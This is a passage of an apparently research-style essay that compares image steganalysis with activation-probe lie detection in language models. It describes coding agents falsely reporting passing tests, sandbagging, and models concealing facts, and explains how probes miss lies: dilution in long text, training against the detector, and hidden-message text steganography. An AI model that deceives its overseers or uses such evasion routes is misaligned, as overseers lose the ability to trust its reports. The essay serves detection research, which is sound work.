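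However, a high error on ALASKA images isn't always due to mismatch. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías trained a rich-model detector on BOSS images and found that its error in detecting HILL messages rose from 24.4% on BOSS images to 48.1% on ALASKA images. The same kind of detector trained on ALASKA images had an error of 29.5%, so mismatch accounts for about 19 points. For the neural network SRNet, the error rose from 25.2% on BOSS to 38.4% on ALASKA, but training it on ALASKA images didn't help, as its error was then 39.4%. The ALASKA images were hard for SRNet even without mismatch, at least with 9,500 training images.

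In the same experiments, the rich-model detector trained on BOSS was tested at a fixed threshold on BOWS2, another standard collection. It caught 493 of 500 stego images but also flagged 446 of 500 innocent ones, a failure that a test on stego images alone would have missed.

### A detector that learned the key

An early neural network for steganalysis seemed to have solved cover-source mismatch. In *Deep learning is a good steganalysis tool when embedding key is reused*, Pibre, Pasquet and colleagues (2015) tried more than 40 network designs against the embedding method S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bits per pixel. Their best network had an error of 7.4%, compared with 24.7% for rich models with an ensemble. When they tested both detectors on 1,008 photographs from six cameras not used for the training images, the rich-model detector's error rose to 48.3%, while the network's fell to 5.2%.

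Both results depended on a flaw in how Pibre and colleagues had made the stego images. A hiding program uses a secret key to generate random numbers, which help determine the pixels it changes. Researchers often use a simulator that makes realistic changes without encoding a message. Roughly, the simulator draws a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and changes the pixel if that number is below the probability the hiding method has assigned to it. Pibre and colleagues had used the same key for every image, so each pixel position always got the same random number.

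If the number for a position is 0.01, a pixel there will change whether its change probability is 0.2 or, in a smoother photograph, 0.02. If the number is 0.95, a pixel there will almost never change in any photograph. Pibre and colleagues mapped the changes across their collection and found positions that changed almost every time and others that never did. The network could learn these positions and check them. Rich models count patterns of neighbouring pixels without recording where they occur, so this information helped them little.

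When each image had its own key, the network's error rose from 7.4% to 45.3%. A larger network reduced the error to 38.1%, which was still much higher than that of rich models. On images from the unfamiliar cameras, each with its own key, the original network's error was 42.1% and the larger network's was 49.0%.

The repeated positions were an artifact, since S-UNIWARD can hide a message without them. They would help a warden catch a sender who reused a key, and other researchers had already used repeated keys to locate hidden bits, but they wouldn't help against a sender who didn't reuse keys. The test on new cameras was demanding, but the detector could pass it by relying on the repeated positions because the map of positions doesn't depend on the camera.

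Removing the layers that average neighbouring values had improved the network's accuracy by more than eight percentage points. This was a clue that the detector depended on exact positions, which averaging blurs. Pibre and colleagues warn that a publicly available version of S-UNIWARD could lead users to make the same mistake, and they suspect that an earlier neural detector by Qian and colleagues had benefited from it.

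Neural networks later succeeded without this help. Singh and colleagues tested SRNet against S-UNIWARD with random keys, and it performed about as well as its designers had reported.

### Training on varied images

The simplest remedy for cover-source mismatch is to train on many sources at once. Giboulot and colleagues made a mixed training set from all their processing methods and kept it the same size as their other training sets. On the Canon images processed with PPG, this reduced the error from 49.5% to 5.3%, compared with 1.5% for a network trained on PPG alone. In the test with five cameras, the error was 0.9 to 3.6 points higher with a mixed set than with training on the right camera. *Effects and Solutions of Cover-Source Mismatch in Image Steganalysis* (Giboulot, Cogranne and colleagues, 2020) had found that earlier detectors built on rich models needed far more examples to benefit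 from mixing.

However, every test source in those experiments was also in the mixture. Abecidan and colleagues tried a harder case, Flickr photographs whose processing they didn't know. They first processed photographs from one camera in 243 ways and measured how well a detector trained on each version worked on the others. They then used a search algorithm to select a few versions that together covered nearly all the rest. They adapted an existing neural network using different training sets and tested it against J-UNIWARD.

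A network trained on Flickr images had an error of 24% on Flickr images. Training on 64,000 images from all 243 versions instead raised the error by 18 points, and training on 64,000 ALASKA images raised it by 19. The best of the five selected sets, with only about 11,000 images, raised it by 10 points to 34%, which is still high but shows that a careful choice of sources can beat a much larger collection. The selection method wasn't reliable, though. Two of the selected sets did no better on Flickr than the full 243 versions, and the set that did best on Flickr lost more accuracy on the older BOSS and BOWS2 images than randomly chosen versions did.

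### A detector for each source

Another approach is to train a separate detector for each source and then choose which one to use. In *Steganalysis with cover-source mismatch and a small learning database* (2014), Pasquet, Bringay and Chaumont sorted images into clusters with similar features and gave each cluster its own detector. They reported that their classifier could match the best earlier results with a training set 100 times smaller, and proposed the clusters as a way to improve it further.

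The weak point is the choice of specialist. *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of choosing across 1,000 kinds of processing. In one, a classifier assigned each image to one of eight specialists. The median loss was 1.4 points compared with a detector trained on exactly the right source, but the loss exceeded 5 points for 8.7% of the sources and reached 25 points for the worst.

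### Adapting to the images under test

If the warden has many images from the same source, he can use them to choose or make suitable training data, even without knowing which ones hide messages. Abecidan and colleagues did this by comparing the main directions in which image features vary in the training and test sets. If *θ*₁, …, *θₙ* are the angles between the two sets of directions, the distance is

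*d* = (sin² *θ*₁ + … + sin² *θₙ*) / *n*.

The measure is 0 when the directions coincide and 1 when they are all at right angles. It works whether the test set contains covers, stego images or both, because processing changes these directions much more than a hidden message does.

Choosing the training source with the smallest distance gave a loss above 5 points in about 2% of cases, even though the researchers had excluded the closest matches to make the test fair. They also adjusted the processing of the training images step by step to reduce the distance. In 88% of 30,000 cases that began with a loss above 20 points, this reduced the loss to 5 points or less. The method relies on having enough test images, all processed the same way. It still worked fairly well with 100 test images, but with only 10 clean images the loss was above 5 points in 45% of cases.

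In 2016, Lerch-Hostalot and Megías had gone further and used no outside training images. They hid a new random message in every image of the test set, A, to make a set B, then hid another in every image of B to make a set C. They trained a classifier to tell A from C and applied it to B. If an image in B looked more like A, its original was probably a cover, now carrying one message. If it looked more like C, the original probably already had a message.

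Against LSB matching at 0.1 bits per pixel, the method classified about 94% of images correctly in a set of 125 covers and 125 stego images. With 125 covers and only 10 stego images, accuracy fell to 70%. With HUGO, on 125 covers and no stego images, it fell to 26%. Because the method tries to divide every set into two groups, it flags innocent senders when no images contain hidden messages. The warden also has to know the hiding method and the approximate message length, so he avoids cover-source mismatch but is still exposed to stego mismatch.

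### An alarm for mismatch

A warden who can't prevent a mismatch might still be able to detect it. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías's 2019 system uses two classifiers. The first separates covers from stego images, and the second separates images with one hidden message from images with two. The system hides an additional message in each test image and checks whether the two classifiers' results are consistent. The second classifier should find one message in the new version if the first labeled the original a cover, and two if the first labeled it a stego image. The system also checks for impossible results, such as an image being labeled a cover just after a message was hidden in it.

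If a classifier is guessing on some of the images, it will get about half of those wrong. When *I* of *N* images produce inconsistent verdicts, the estimated error is therefore

error ≈ *I* / (2*N*).

For the detector trained on BOSS and tested on ALASKA, 950 of 1,000 images were inconsistent, which gives an estimated error of 47.5%. The true error was 48.1%. When training and test images both came from BOSS, the estimated error was 24.1% and the true error was 24.4%. Neither estimate required labels for the test images.

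The estimate is much less reliable when the test messages differ in length from the training messages. After training on messages of 0.6 bits per pixel, the system predicted an error of 18.0% on messages of 0.4, but the true error was 28.2%. Such underestimates are dangerous because they make a detector look better than it is. The estimate can also be too low when the test set has no images with hidden messages. In one LSB matching test on 500 innocent BOWS2 images, the estimated error was 8.4%, but the detector wrongly flagged 21% of the images.

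Consistent verdicts can also be wrong. When the detector of HILL trained on BOSS was tested on BOWS2 images, the system marked 873 of 1,000 as inconsistent, a correct sign that the detector was unreliable on that collection. But the detector had misclassified 90 of the 127 images that passed the checks, so the checks couldn't identify which individual verdicts to trust.

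## Must a lying model leave a readable trace?

Detectors of hidden messages failed because they measured the wrong statistic or had trained on the wrong photographs. But even with perfect training data, no detector can tell images with hidden messages from ordinary ones if the two are similar enough. A lying language model could escape detection in the same way if its internal state could look the same whether or not it was lying. The main reason to think the states must differ is that a liar has to keep track of the truth.

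### The limit on any detector

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a choice between two hypotheses: either an image comes from the distribution of covers, *P*_C, or it comes from the distribution of stego images, *P*_S. He measures the difference between them by their relative entropy,

*D* = Σ *P*_C(*x*) log₂(*P*_C(*x*)/*P*_S(*x*)),

where the sum runs over every possible image *x*. It is 0 bits when the distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. For example, if the last bit of some pixel is 1 in 50% of covers and 60% of stego images, the relative entropy for that pixel is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.4), or about 0.03 bits.

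A detector reduces each image to a verdict, and processing data can never increase relative entropy. So if a detector wrongly flags a share *α* of covers and misses a share *β* of stego images, then

*α* log₂(*α*/(1 − *β*)) + (1 − *α*) log₂((1 − *α*)/*β*) ≤ *D*.

With no false alarms, *α* is 0 and the left side becomes log₂(1/*β*). If *D* is at most *ε* bits, then *β* ≥ 2^(−*ε*). At *ε* = 0.1 the detector misses at least 93% of stego images, and at *ε* = 1 it misses at least half. Allowing a false positive rate of 1% doesn't help much, since at *ε* = 0.1 the detector still catches fewer than 10% of stego images. The bound holds for every possible detector.

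One might expect twice as many pixels to hold twice as long a message at the same risk. In fact the safe length grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, a result known as the square-root law. In the simplest version that Ker (2010) presents in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, a cover is a series of *n* independent random bits, each of which is 1 with probability *p*. A message of size *m* takes over each bit with probability *m*/*n*, and the bits it takes over are 1 with a different probability *q*. Every bit's chance of being 1 therefore shifts by (*q* − *p*)*m*/*n*. For small shifts, relative entropy is proportional to the square of the shift, and adding it up over *n* bits gives

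*D* ≈ (*q* − *p*)²*m*² / (2 ln 2 · *p*(1 − *p*)*n*).

This stays constant only if *m* grows in proportion to √*n*. If *m* grows faster, the warden can make a detector as accurate as they like. If *m* grows more slowly, every detector eventually does little better than guessing.

With *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.6 and a million pixels, a message of size 1,000 gives a relative entropy of 0.029 bits, so a detector without false alarms misses at least 98% of such messages. With 100 million pixels, a message of size 10,000 is equally safe from detection. A message of size 100,000 would take up the same share of the pixels as the first message, but it would raise the relative entropy to 2.9 bits and lower the guaranteed miss rate to 14%.

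Neighboring pixels in real photographs are correlated. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, proved the square-root law for covers in which each pixel depends on the one before. But a sender with many images can sometimes hide more. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, describe senders who use a detector to decide which images should carry most of the message. In earlier experiments with up to 16,000 images, the safe message length grew roughly as *n*^0.85, so 100 times as many images could carry about 50 times as much, where the square-root law allows 10 times. This is probably because some images barely change a detector's score even when they carry a message.

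Perfect hiding, with a relative entropy of zero, requires the sender to know the distribution of covers exactly. Fridrich says in Scientific American's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* that this will never happen with real photographs, because they are too complex to model. With machine-generated text, the distribution is known, because a language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then picks one at random. If two words are equally likely, the program can choose between them using a bit of an encrypted message instead of a random number, and the text will have exactly the same distribution as ordinary output. Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues extended this idea to unequal probabilities and estimate that 30 seconds of machine-generated voicemail could conceal about 225 kilobytes. No warden who sees only the output can detect this, but one who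 could watch the program choose its words would see that it was using a message to choose them.

### Why a liar needs the truth

Cachin's bound applies to lies too. A coding agent that falsely reports "every test passed" uses the same words as an honest agent whose tests did pass. The relative entropy between the two reports is zero, so no detector given only the report can do better than guessing. A detector needs other evidence, such as the test log or the model's activations. Extra evidence can't reduce the relative entropy, but activations increase it only if they differ between lying and honest models.

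FAR.AI's deception team proposed that a strategic deceiver must differ in at least one respect from a model that isn't deceiving, because it needs an internal representation of the truth. Suppose an agent is hiding three failed tests, all on dates before 1970, and the user asks for a demonstration. To keep the failures hidden, the agent must choose a date after 1970. If the user asks about old records, it must change the subject or invent an explanation. The replies that hide the failures depend on which tests failed, so an agent that reliably gives such replies must carry that information somewhere.

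The same fact about data processing that limits the warden makes this precise. Let *F* be the hidden fact, *h* all the activations and *R* the replies. The model computes its replies from its activations, so

*I*(*F*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*F*; *h*),

where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If the replies vary with the hidden fact, the activations must vary with it at least as much. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* supports the first step of the argument, since it holds that a system may track the truth because doing so serves its other goals. But it also argues that existing probes can miss what a model believes.

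The argument shows only that the information exists. An honest agent also needs to know which tests failed, so finding this knowledge in the activations doesn't reveal a liar. A detector has to compare this knowledge with what the agent says, and raise an alarm when the activations indicate that tests failed but the agent reports that they passed. So it must read the relevant fact correctly from the activations, which is harder than showing that the fact is there.

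### Information that a probe can't read

A linear probe can fail even when the activations contain all the information it needs. Suppose a network represents a true statement by setting two activations to (0, 0) or (1, 1), and a false one by setting them to (0, 1) or (1, 0). If the patterns are equally common, each activation averages 0.5 for both true and false statements. Any linear score *w*·*h* + *b* therefore has the same average for both, so no choice of weights can separate them. A small nonlinear classifier could.

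The probe may also read activations at the wrong position. A language model can use information from earlier tokens, so the information that three tests failed may be in the activations for the test log and affect the answer only slightly when the agent writes its report. A probe that reads the activations at the last word of the report could then miss it.

A linear probe may work only on the kind of task it was trained for. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* compares linear probes that separate a model's correct answers from its mistakes. Probes trained on different tasks had little in common, and when the training favoured using few activations, they relied on almost entirely different ones. Combining probes from several tasks didn't solve the problem. Because a model can make mistakes without lying, the result is about truth in general and only indirectly about lies.

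Even so, the information a model uses to lie should be available in a fairly simple form at some point in the network. To use a fact, later layers have to extract it from earlier ones, and much of what they do is multiply activations by weights and add the results, as a linear probe does. A probe that fails to transfer may have learned a direction specific to one task from its training examples, even though a more general direction exists. This gives researchers a reason to keep looking, but knowing that the right direction probably exists isn't enough for someone who has to rely on a probe now.

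Even a simple trace doesn't have to be the same in every situation. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted the directions for traits such as assertiveness while a model played various characters, and found that they differed between characters. Probes for the same trait also varied in how well they worked. That study wasn't about lying, but a truth probe built on a model's default persona could have the same problem.

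### Reflexes and personas

An agent that always says its tests passed doesn't need to know the results. The argument from consistent lying doesn't apply to it, and if lying means knowingly saying something false, the agent may not be lying. This complicates tests of lie detectors, because researchers often train a model to make false statements for these tests, and the training can just as easily produce a reflex as a lie. Cooney and colleagues found that existing model organisms often fail to meet the requirement that the model verifiably believe the opposite of what it says. When a detector doesn't flag such a model's false statements, the reason may be that the model wasn't lying.

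Personas raise a similar question. A model asked to speak as Aristotle may say that the Sun orbits the Earth. It might represent this claim as false even as it makes it, in which case a probe could flag a statement that deceives nobody. It might also temporarily represent the claim as true, which would leave a probe with nothing to flag.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to speak as a European scholar living in 1500. The models said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500 were true, compared with a baseline of 3% to 6%. Truth probe readings on these statements also shifted towards "true". This looks like a change of belief that the probes correctly detected.

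Ghosh then tested whether the direction that the probe reads helps to produce the answers. The standard way to remove a direction is to replace the activations *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u*,

where *u* is the direction scaled to length 1. After this step *u*·*h*′ is zero for every statement, so a probe that reads along *u* can no longer tell any two statements apart. If the persona changed the answers by changing the model's position along this direction, removing it should restore the modern answers. In fact, removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. If a persona had raised the share of falsehoods endorsed from 5% to 65%, a cut of 13% would bring it down to about 57%.

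A probe placed where the model produces its answer did little better. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the direction it read accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh found similar results when the models wrote full sentences and when he used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. So a probe can predict a model's answers very well while reading something the model hardly uses to produce them.

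The truth direction is therefore close to an artifact, because these answers don't need it. A model could in principle lose the signal, through an update or training against the probe, and keep giving the same false answers. But Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect, and he tested only linear probes. The model may also hold several copies of the information about truth, in which case removing one would change little. The scholar of 1500 has no secret to protect, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model could keep up a lie under questioning without using information about the truth.

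*When role playing do models believe what they say* used a stricter comparison. It tested models on pairs of statements about the same topic. Both statements in each pair are false today, but the character's contemporaries would have believed only one of them. This separates what a character would say from what is true. Prompting a model to play a character, giving it examples and fine-tuning it on the character's answers all changed what it said but had little effect on the readings of truth probes. Training that made a model broadly misaligned changed the readings a great deal.

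The two studies disagree about how far a prompt alone can shift a truth probe's readings, but they agree that a persona can change a model's answers even when the direction the probe reads contributes little to the change. If the readings do stay the same under a prompted persona, that is good for lie detection, because the probe still shows that the model represents its statement as false. A detector would then have to distinguish role-play from lying, which is a labelling problem that better access to what the model represents as true doesn't solve.

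### What people would believe

A probe trained on human labels may learn to predict the labels instead of the truth. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may have detected that the diamond is gone, but the people watching see nothing wrong.

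To learn what the AI knows, they train a second system, called a reporter, to read its activations and say whether the diamond is there. They can label only the cases they understand. One possible reporter, the direct translator, reads what the AI knows. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. The two give the same answer on every case that people have labelled correctly, so training gives no reason to prefer either. They differ once the picture covers the lens, because the human simulator still reports that the diamond is safe.

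Choosing the simpler reporter doesn't reliably solve the problem. A more capable AI may use concepts that are hard to translate into human terms, and imitating a person could then be easier than translating. So a method that finds the direct translator in today's models might find the human simulator in a later one.

The worry applies to truth in general but is especially serious for lies. A successful lie is a false statement that people believe, so a human simulator scores it as true and fails in just the cases where a detector is most needed. A simple probe can't simulate a person by itself, but a model that plans to deceive someone has reason to predict what that person will believe, and the probe can read that prediction from the model.

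Researchers can guard against this when they can check the truth another way. An engineer can rerun the coding agent's tests and label a convincing report as false. A training set can also include popular misconceptions, such as that bats are blind, which a human simulator would score as true. This doesn't work when nobody can check the facts, for instance if a model misrepresents the weaknesses of a design that no expert understands.

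### Sentences about the probe itself

In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) argues that no truth probe can be right about every sentence. He adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can fully define truth for its own sentences. Take the sentence "The probe scores this sentence as false." If the probe scores it as false, the sentence is true, and if the probe scores it as true, the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong either way. The argument applies to both linear and nonlinear probes.

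Jansma tried this on a small scale with the model Qwen3.5-4B. He trained a probe on 120 sentences, and it classified 94% of 36 new ones correctly. Its scores for paradoxical sentences were erratic. Self-reference alone wasn't the cause, since the probe correctly scored "This sentence is written in English" as true.

One reply is to allow degrees of truth between 0 and 1. If the sentence "This sentence is not true" has the value *x*, it must also have the value 1 − *x*, so *x* = 1/2 and the contradiction disappears. But "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5" brings the contradiction back. Any score below 0.5 makes the sentence true, so its score should be 1, while any other score makes it false, so its score should be 0. Ruling out such sentences restores consistency only by limiting what the language can express.

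None of this is a serious obstacle to detecting lies. A detector needs to identify what the model believes, and beliefs can be false. Suppose a probe reads the model's beliefs perfectly, and consider the sentence "The probe reads this sentence as something the model disbelieves." If the model believes the sentence, the probe reads it as believed, so the sentence is false and the model has a false belief. If the model disbelieves it, the sentence is true and the model is wrong to disbelieve it. Neither case involves a contradiction. Even a probe for truth could be right about failed tests and missing diamonds while getting every paradox wrong.

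### Where the comparison with steganalysis holds

In steganography, people on both sides adapt, and a sender who learns that one method is detectable can switch to another the same day. A language model changes mainly when its developers train it, choose between versions or replace it. If they reward it for passing a detector, training can exploit what the detector misses, as HUGO's designers did on purpose. Developers can avoid applying this pressure, whereas a warden can't stop a sender from adapting. They can also keep some detectors out of training. Dworetzky and Fridrich found that senders who plan with one detector while the warden uses another can generally hide less, whichever side has the better detector. Their experiments were on images, but the results suggest that a detector kept out of training is more useful than its test accuracy indicates.

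A hidden message is unrelated to the photograph that carries it, so the sender can shorten it, spread it over more images or leave it out without making the photograph look wrong. An agent that conceals failed tests can't discard the fact that they failed if it has to keep its story consistent. This is the main reason to expect more from deception detectors than from steganalysis. The detectors' advantage shrinks when the agent tells a single short lie that nobody follows up. An agent can also lie rarely. The square-root law would be a fair guide to that situation if each lie left only a faint statistical trace, so that the defender had to pool evidence from many responses. But lying rarely doesn't hide a lie that leaves a clear sign on its own.

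The warden sees only the finished image and lacks the sender's key. A developer can see every weight and activation, and can run the same model again with a different prompt or ask it a follow-up question. If a model encoded the truth in scrambled form, its method for unscrambling it would be in its weights, although finding that method could be very difficult. Customers who use a model over the internet usually see only its text, so their position is much closer to the warden's.

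Retraining a detector is easier in steganalysis than in deception detection, because researchers can easily produce labelled examples. Developers often can't be sure what a model believed, so a retrained probe may learn from wrong labels. However, they can also retrain the model itself. This could make the model more honest or its internal state easier to read, but it could also teach the model to lie in ways the detector misses.

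## What do deception detectors respond to besides deception?

The steganalysis network that memorised the positions fixed by a reused key had detected a real difference between its two classes of images, but the difference existed only because of how researchers had made the images. Researchers who train deception probes also make their own examples, usually by telling a model to lie. A probe can then score well by responding to the instruction, or to something else that came with it, rather than to deception.

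### Paired instructions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) wanted a probe that detects the intention to deceive rather than false sentences. They took simple factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, and inserted each as the model's reply to two prompts. One prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other told it to pretend to be a dishonest person. They recorded the activations at every token of the reply except the last five, then trained a logistic regression to tell which instruction the model had been given. Dropping the last tokens means the probe is trained on partial sentences such as "The blue whale is the", which are not yet true or false.

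When a probe is trained on pairs of identical replies, only one of which follows an instruction to be dishonest, it can't use the replies' wording or topic to tell them apart. But it can still use the instruction, so we can't tell from the training data whether the probe detects an intention to deceive or a prompt that asked for dishonesty.

The probe nevertheless worked in settings that have little in common with statements about whales. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on scenarios such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of one's abilities) and concealing insider trading.

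These scores show that the probe ranks responses well in such scenarios, but not what it uses to rank them. To find out, researchers need to test it on cases where the usual signs of deception appear without deception, or where honest and deceptive responses follow the same prompt.

### Sarcasm, recitals and diluted lies

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran two of the original probes on responses that deceive nobody, in which a model made sarcastic remarks, played a game of "wrong answers only" or recited an actor's line. One probe had been trained on the paired instructions and the other on role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of these responses as deceptive.

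Falsehood alone doesn't explain the false positives. When the model translated or paraphrased somebody else's lie, the false positive rate stayed below 36%, even though the text still contained the lie. Speaking as a character also seems to matter, but differently for each probe. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant who sincerely held false beliefs, the false positive rate was 96% for the role-playing probe and 4% for the paired-instruction probe. Gupta and colleagues averaged scores over the whole response, including the final tokens, which the paired-instruction probe wasn't trained on, and this may have affected its results.

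Averaging a probe's scores across tokens can also hide a lie. Suppose a 400-token report contains a 20-token lie, and the probe gives each token of the lie a score of 6 and every other token 0. The report averages 0.3. With a threshold of 1, the probe would miss this report but flag an honest short story whose tokens all score 1.5.

Parrack and colleagues (2025) compared monitors that read only text with monitors that also had a probe's score, and found that the probes helped only a little. Natarajan and colleagues report that a "deception dilution" dataset in that study showed that the probes relied on spurious correlations, and that they often flagged fiction and role-play. Gupta and colleagues cite the same study as warning that surrounding honest text can mask a localised deceptive signal. These results suggest that the probes respond to the kind of writing, such as invention as opposed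 to factual recall, and that deception is harder to detect in a long agent transcript than in a single sentence.

### The same prompt for truth and lies

von Klinski and colleagues tested directly how much probes depend on the prompt. They gave three models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. For each question, they collected a true answer under an ordinary assistant prompt and a false one under the persona prompt. A probe could separate these answers just by recognising the prompt. They then placed both answers after the persona prompt and scored them again. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

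| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Paired honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Role-playing scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| DolusChat, with one prompt per pair | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Facts plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

With the prompt held constant, the paired-instruction probe did slightly worse than guessing, as we would expect if it had mostly learned to recognise the instruction. The definition of lying might also explain its score. Von Klinski and colleagues count any contradiction of the assistant's normal belief as a lie, but a model playing a flat-earther may not be deceiving anyone, so a perfect detector of intent might score both answers alike and get 0.5. That can't explain the 0.328 of the "Did you lie?" probe, which tended to rate the true answers as more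 dishonest than the false ones. The true answer disobeys the persona prompt and is improbable under it, and a probe that gives higher lying scores to answers with either property would reverse the order.

The probes in the last two rows were trained on data without the giveaway. DolusChat, a dataset by Cundy and Gleave, pairs truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt, and the probe trained on it hardly changed. Von Klinski and colleagues built the last probe. Some of its training examples instruct the model to always answer "No", even when the right answer is "Yes", and these examples are labeled by whether the answer is true, regardless of the instruction. The probe is still linear and fitted by logistic regression, so the improvement came mainly from better examples.

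Passing such tests doesn't rule out other artifacts. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored nearly perfectly on separate tests for obedience, likelihood and a persona's beliefs. Its score still fell to 0.171 when true and false answers shared a prompt, so it must have been responding to something that none of those tests isolated.

### Two thousand probes

If these probes measured deception in general, the exact wording of the instruction used to train them shouldn't matter much. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on the model Gemma 2 9B to see what did matter. They varied the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the tokens the probe read and the layer it read them from. They then used an analysis of variance, which divides the differences in AUROC among these choices. For one choice, such as the instructions, the share is

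share = Σ *n*ₖ(*m*ₖ − *m*)² / Σ (*s* − *m*)²,

where *s* is the AUROC of a single probe, *m* is the average over all probes, and *m*ₖ is the average over the *n*ₖ probes that used option *k*. A share of 1 would mean that probes with the same instructions always scored the same, whatever else changed.

The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the factual statements and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend on the options tried, and the dozens of instruction pairs could vary more than the three layers could. Still, changing a few words in the prompts can produce a very different detector.

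Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture deceptive intent rather than the content of a statement. The result would also fit a probe that recognises particular instructions, because intent and instruction always occur together in the training data. In one example, a model whose role is to protect Boeing's reputation is asked about software problems on the 737 MAX. The probe with the default instructions flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. A probe for disobedience would do the same, since the truth went against the model's role.

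Researchers have also tested whether different kinds of deception need different probes. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds, including bluffs, hoaxes, evasions and partial truths, trained a probe on each kind, and compared the probes on ten datasets. The default probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen with separate validation examples, reached 0.721, while picking the best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest improvement was on questions from the MASK benchmark where a model faces pressure to misstate a known fact. The default probe scored 0.374 on these, worse than guessing (0.5), and a probe trained on giving convenient but inaccurate answers scored 0.697.

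The gain of 0.108 is an upper bound on what choosing one of these 16 specialised probes for each dataset could achieve on the same data. Natarajan and colleagues ran every probe on each dataset and kept the one that did best according to that dataset's labels, which someone monitoring a deployed model wouldn't have. Choosing the highest score also favours probes that scored well by chance. If all 16 probes had a true AUROC of 0.70 and their measured scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest score would average about 0.75.

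Some of the advantage of matching is real. A probe chosen on half of a dataset came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice. In a further test, the model was told which kind of deception to practise, and the matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases. But the deception was again produced by instruction, so this test may share the artifact of the training data.

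### Lies that the transcript doesn't reveal

Liars' Bench, a collection by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025), tests detectors on lies that vary in subject and in the model's reason for lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* describes four of its parts. In the Convincing Game, the prompt tells a model to persuade the user of something it doesn't believe, such as that it is human. In another part, researchers trained models to know a user's gender and keep it secret, and a model counts as lying if it denies knowing. The other two put models in harmful contexts. In one, a model answers a multiple-choice question about biosecurity or cybersecurity incorrectly after giving a different answer earlier, and in the other it misreports what it knows.

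According to the summary in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), existing detectors systematically failed on some of these lies, especially when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie. A reader can spot the lie in the Convincing Game from its instructions, and the default probe in Natarajan and colleagues' study had an AUROC of 0.984 on it. But a model's denial that it knows someone's gender looks the same whether or not the model knows it. The detectors here respond to visible evidence of a lie, which may be absent from the most dangerous lies.

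Goyal and colleagues used data from Liars' Bench to train detectors on some kinds of lie and test them on others. Giving a detector activations from more layers didn't always help it detect kinds of lie it hadn't been trained on. More layers contain more information about deception, but also more features that just happen to fit the training examples.

Detecting lies that nobody requested is particularly important, but detectors can be much worse at it. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) split the deceptive responses in a test set by whether the prompt had told the model to deceive. Detectors for two Llama models had AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 on instructed deception and 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous deception.

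A combined score would have hidden this failure. Only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive responses (about 9%) were spontaneous. A detector that ranked all the instructed lies perfectly and scored 0.61 on the spontaneous ones would have an overall AUROC of 0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.61, or about 0.96.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the activation directions for instructed and spontaneous deception are related but far from identical. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) built scenarios with an incentive to deceive and compared the model's responses with those it gave when instructed to deceive. The directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrications (an angle of about 59 degrees) and 0.435 for omissions, compared with about 0.011 expected for random directions.

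A probe trained on spontaneous deception reached a balanced accuracy of 0.980 on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.893 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.934 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. Probes that also had to identify the type of deception did much worse. Those trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Luikham suggests that noisier labels may have kept the probes trained on spontaneous deception from relying on features of one setting. Spontaneous deception looks like the better training data here, though it is harder to collect and label.

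A probe that detects lies on new topics has not necessarily learned to detect deception. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on lies about one subject, such as history, and they perfectly separated lies from truths about two other subjects (AUROC 1.000). But all the subjects used the same prompt template, which the probes may have learned instead of deception.

### Anthropic's fine-tuned detectors

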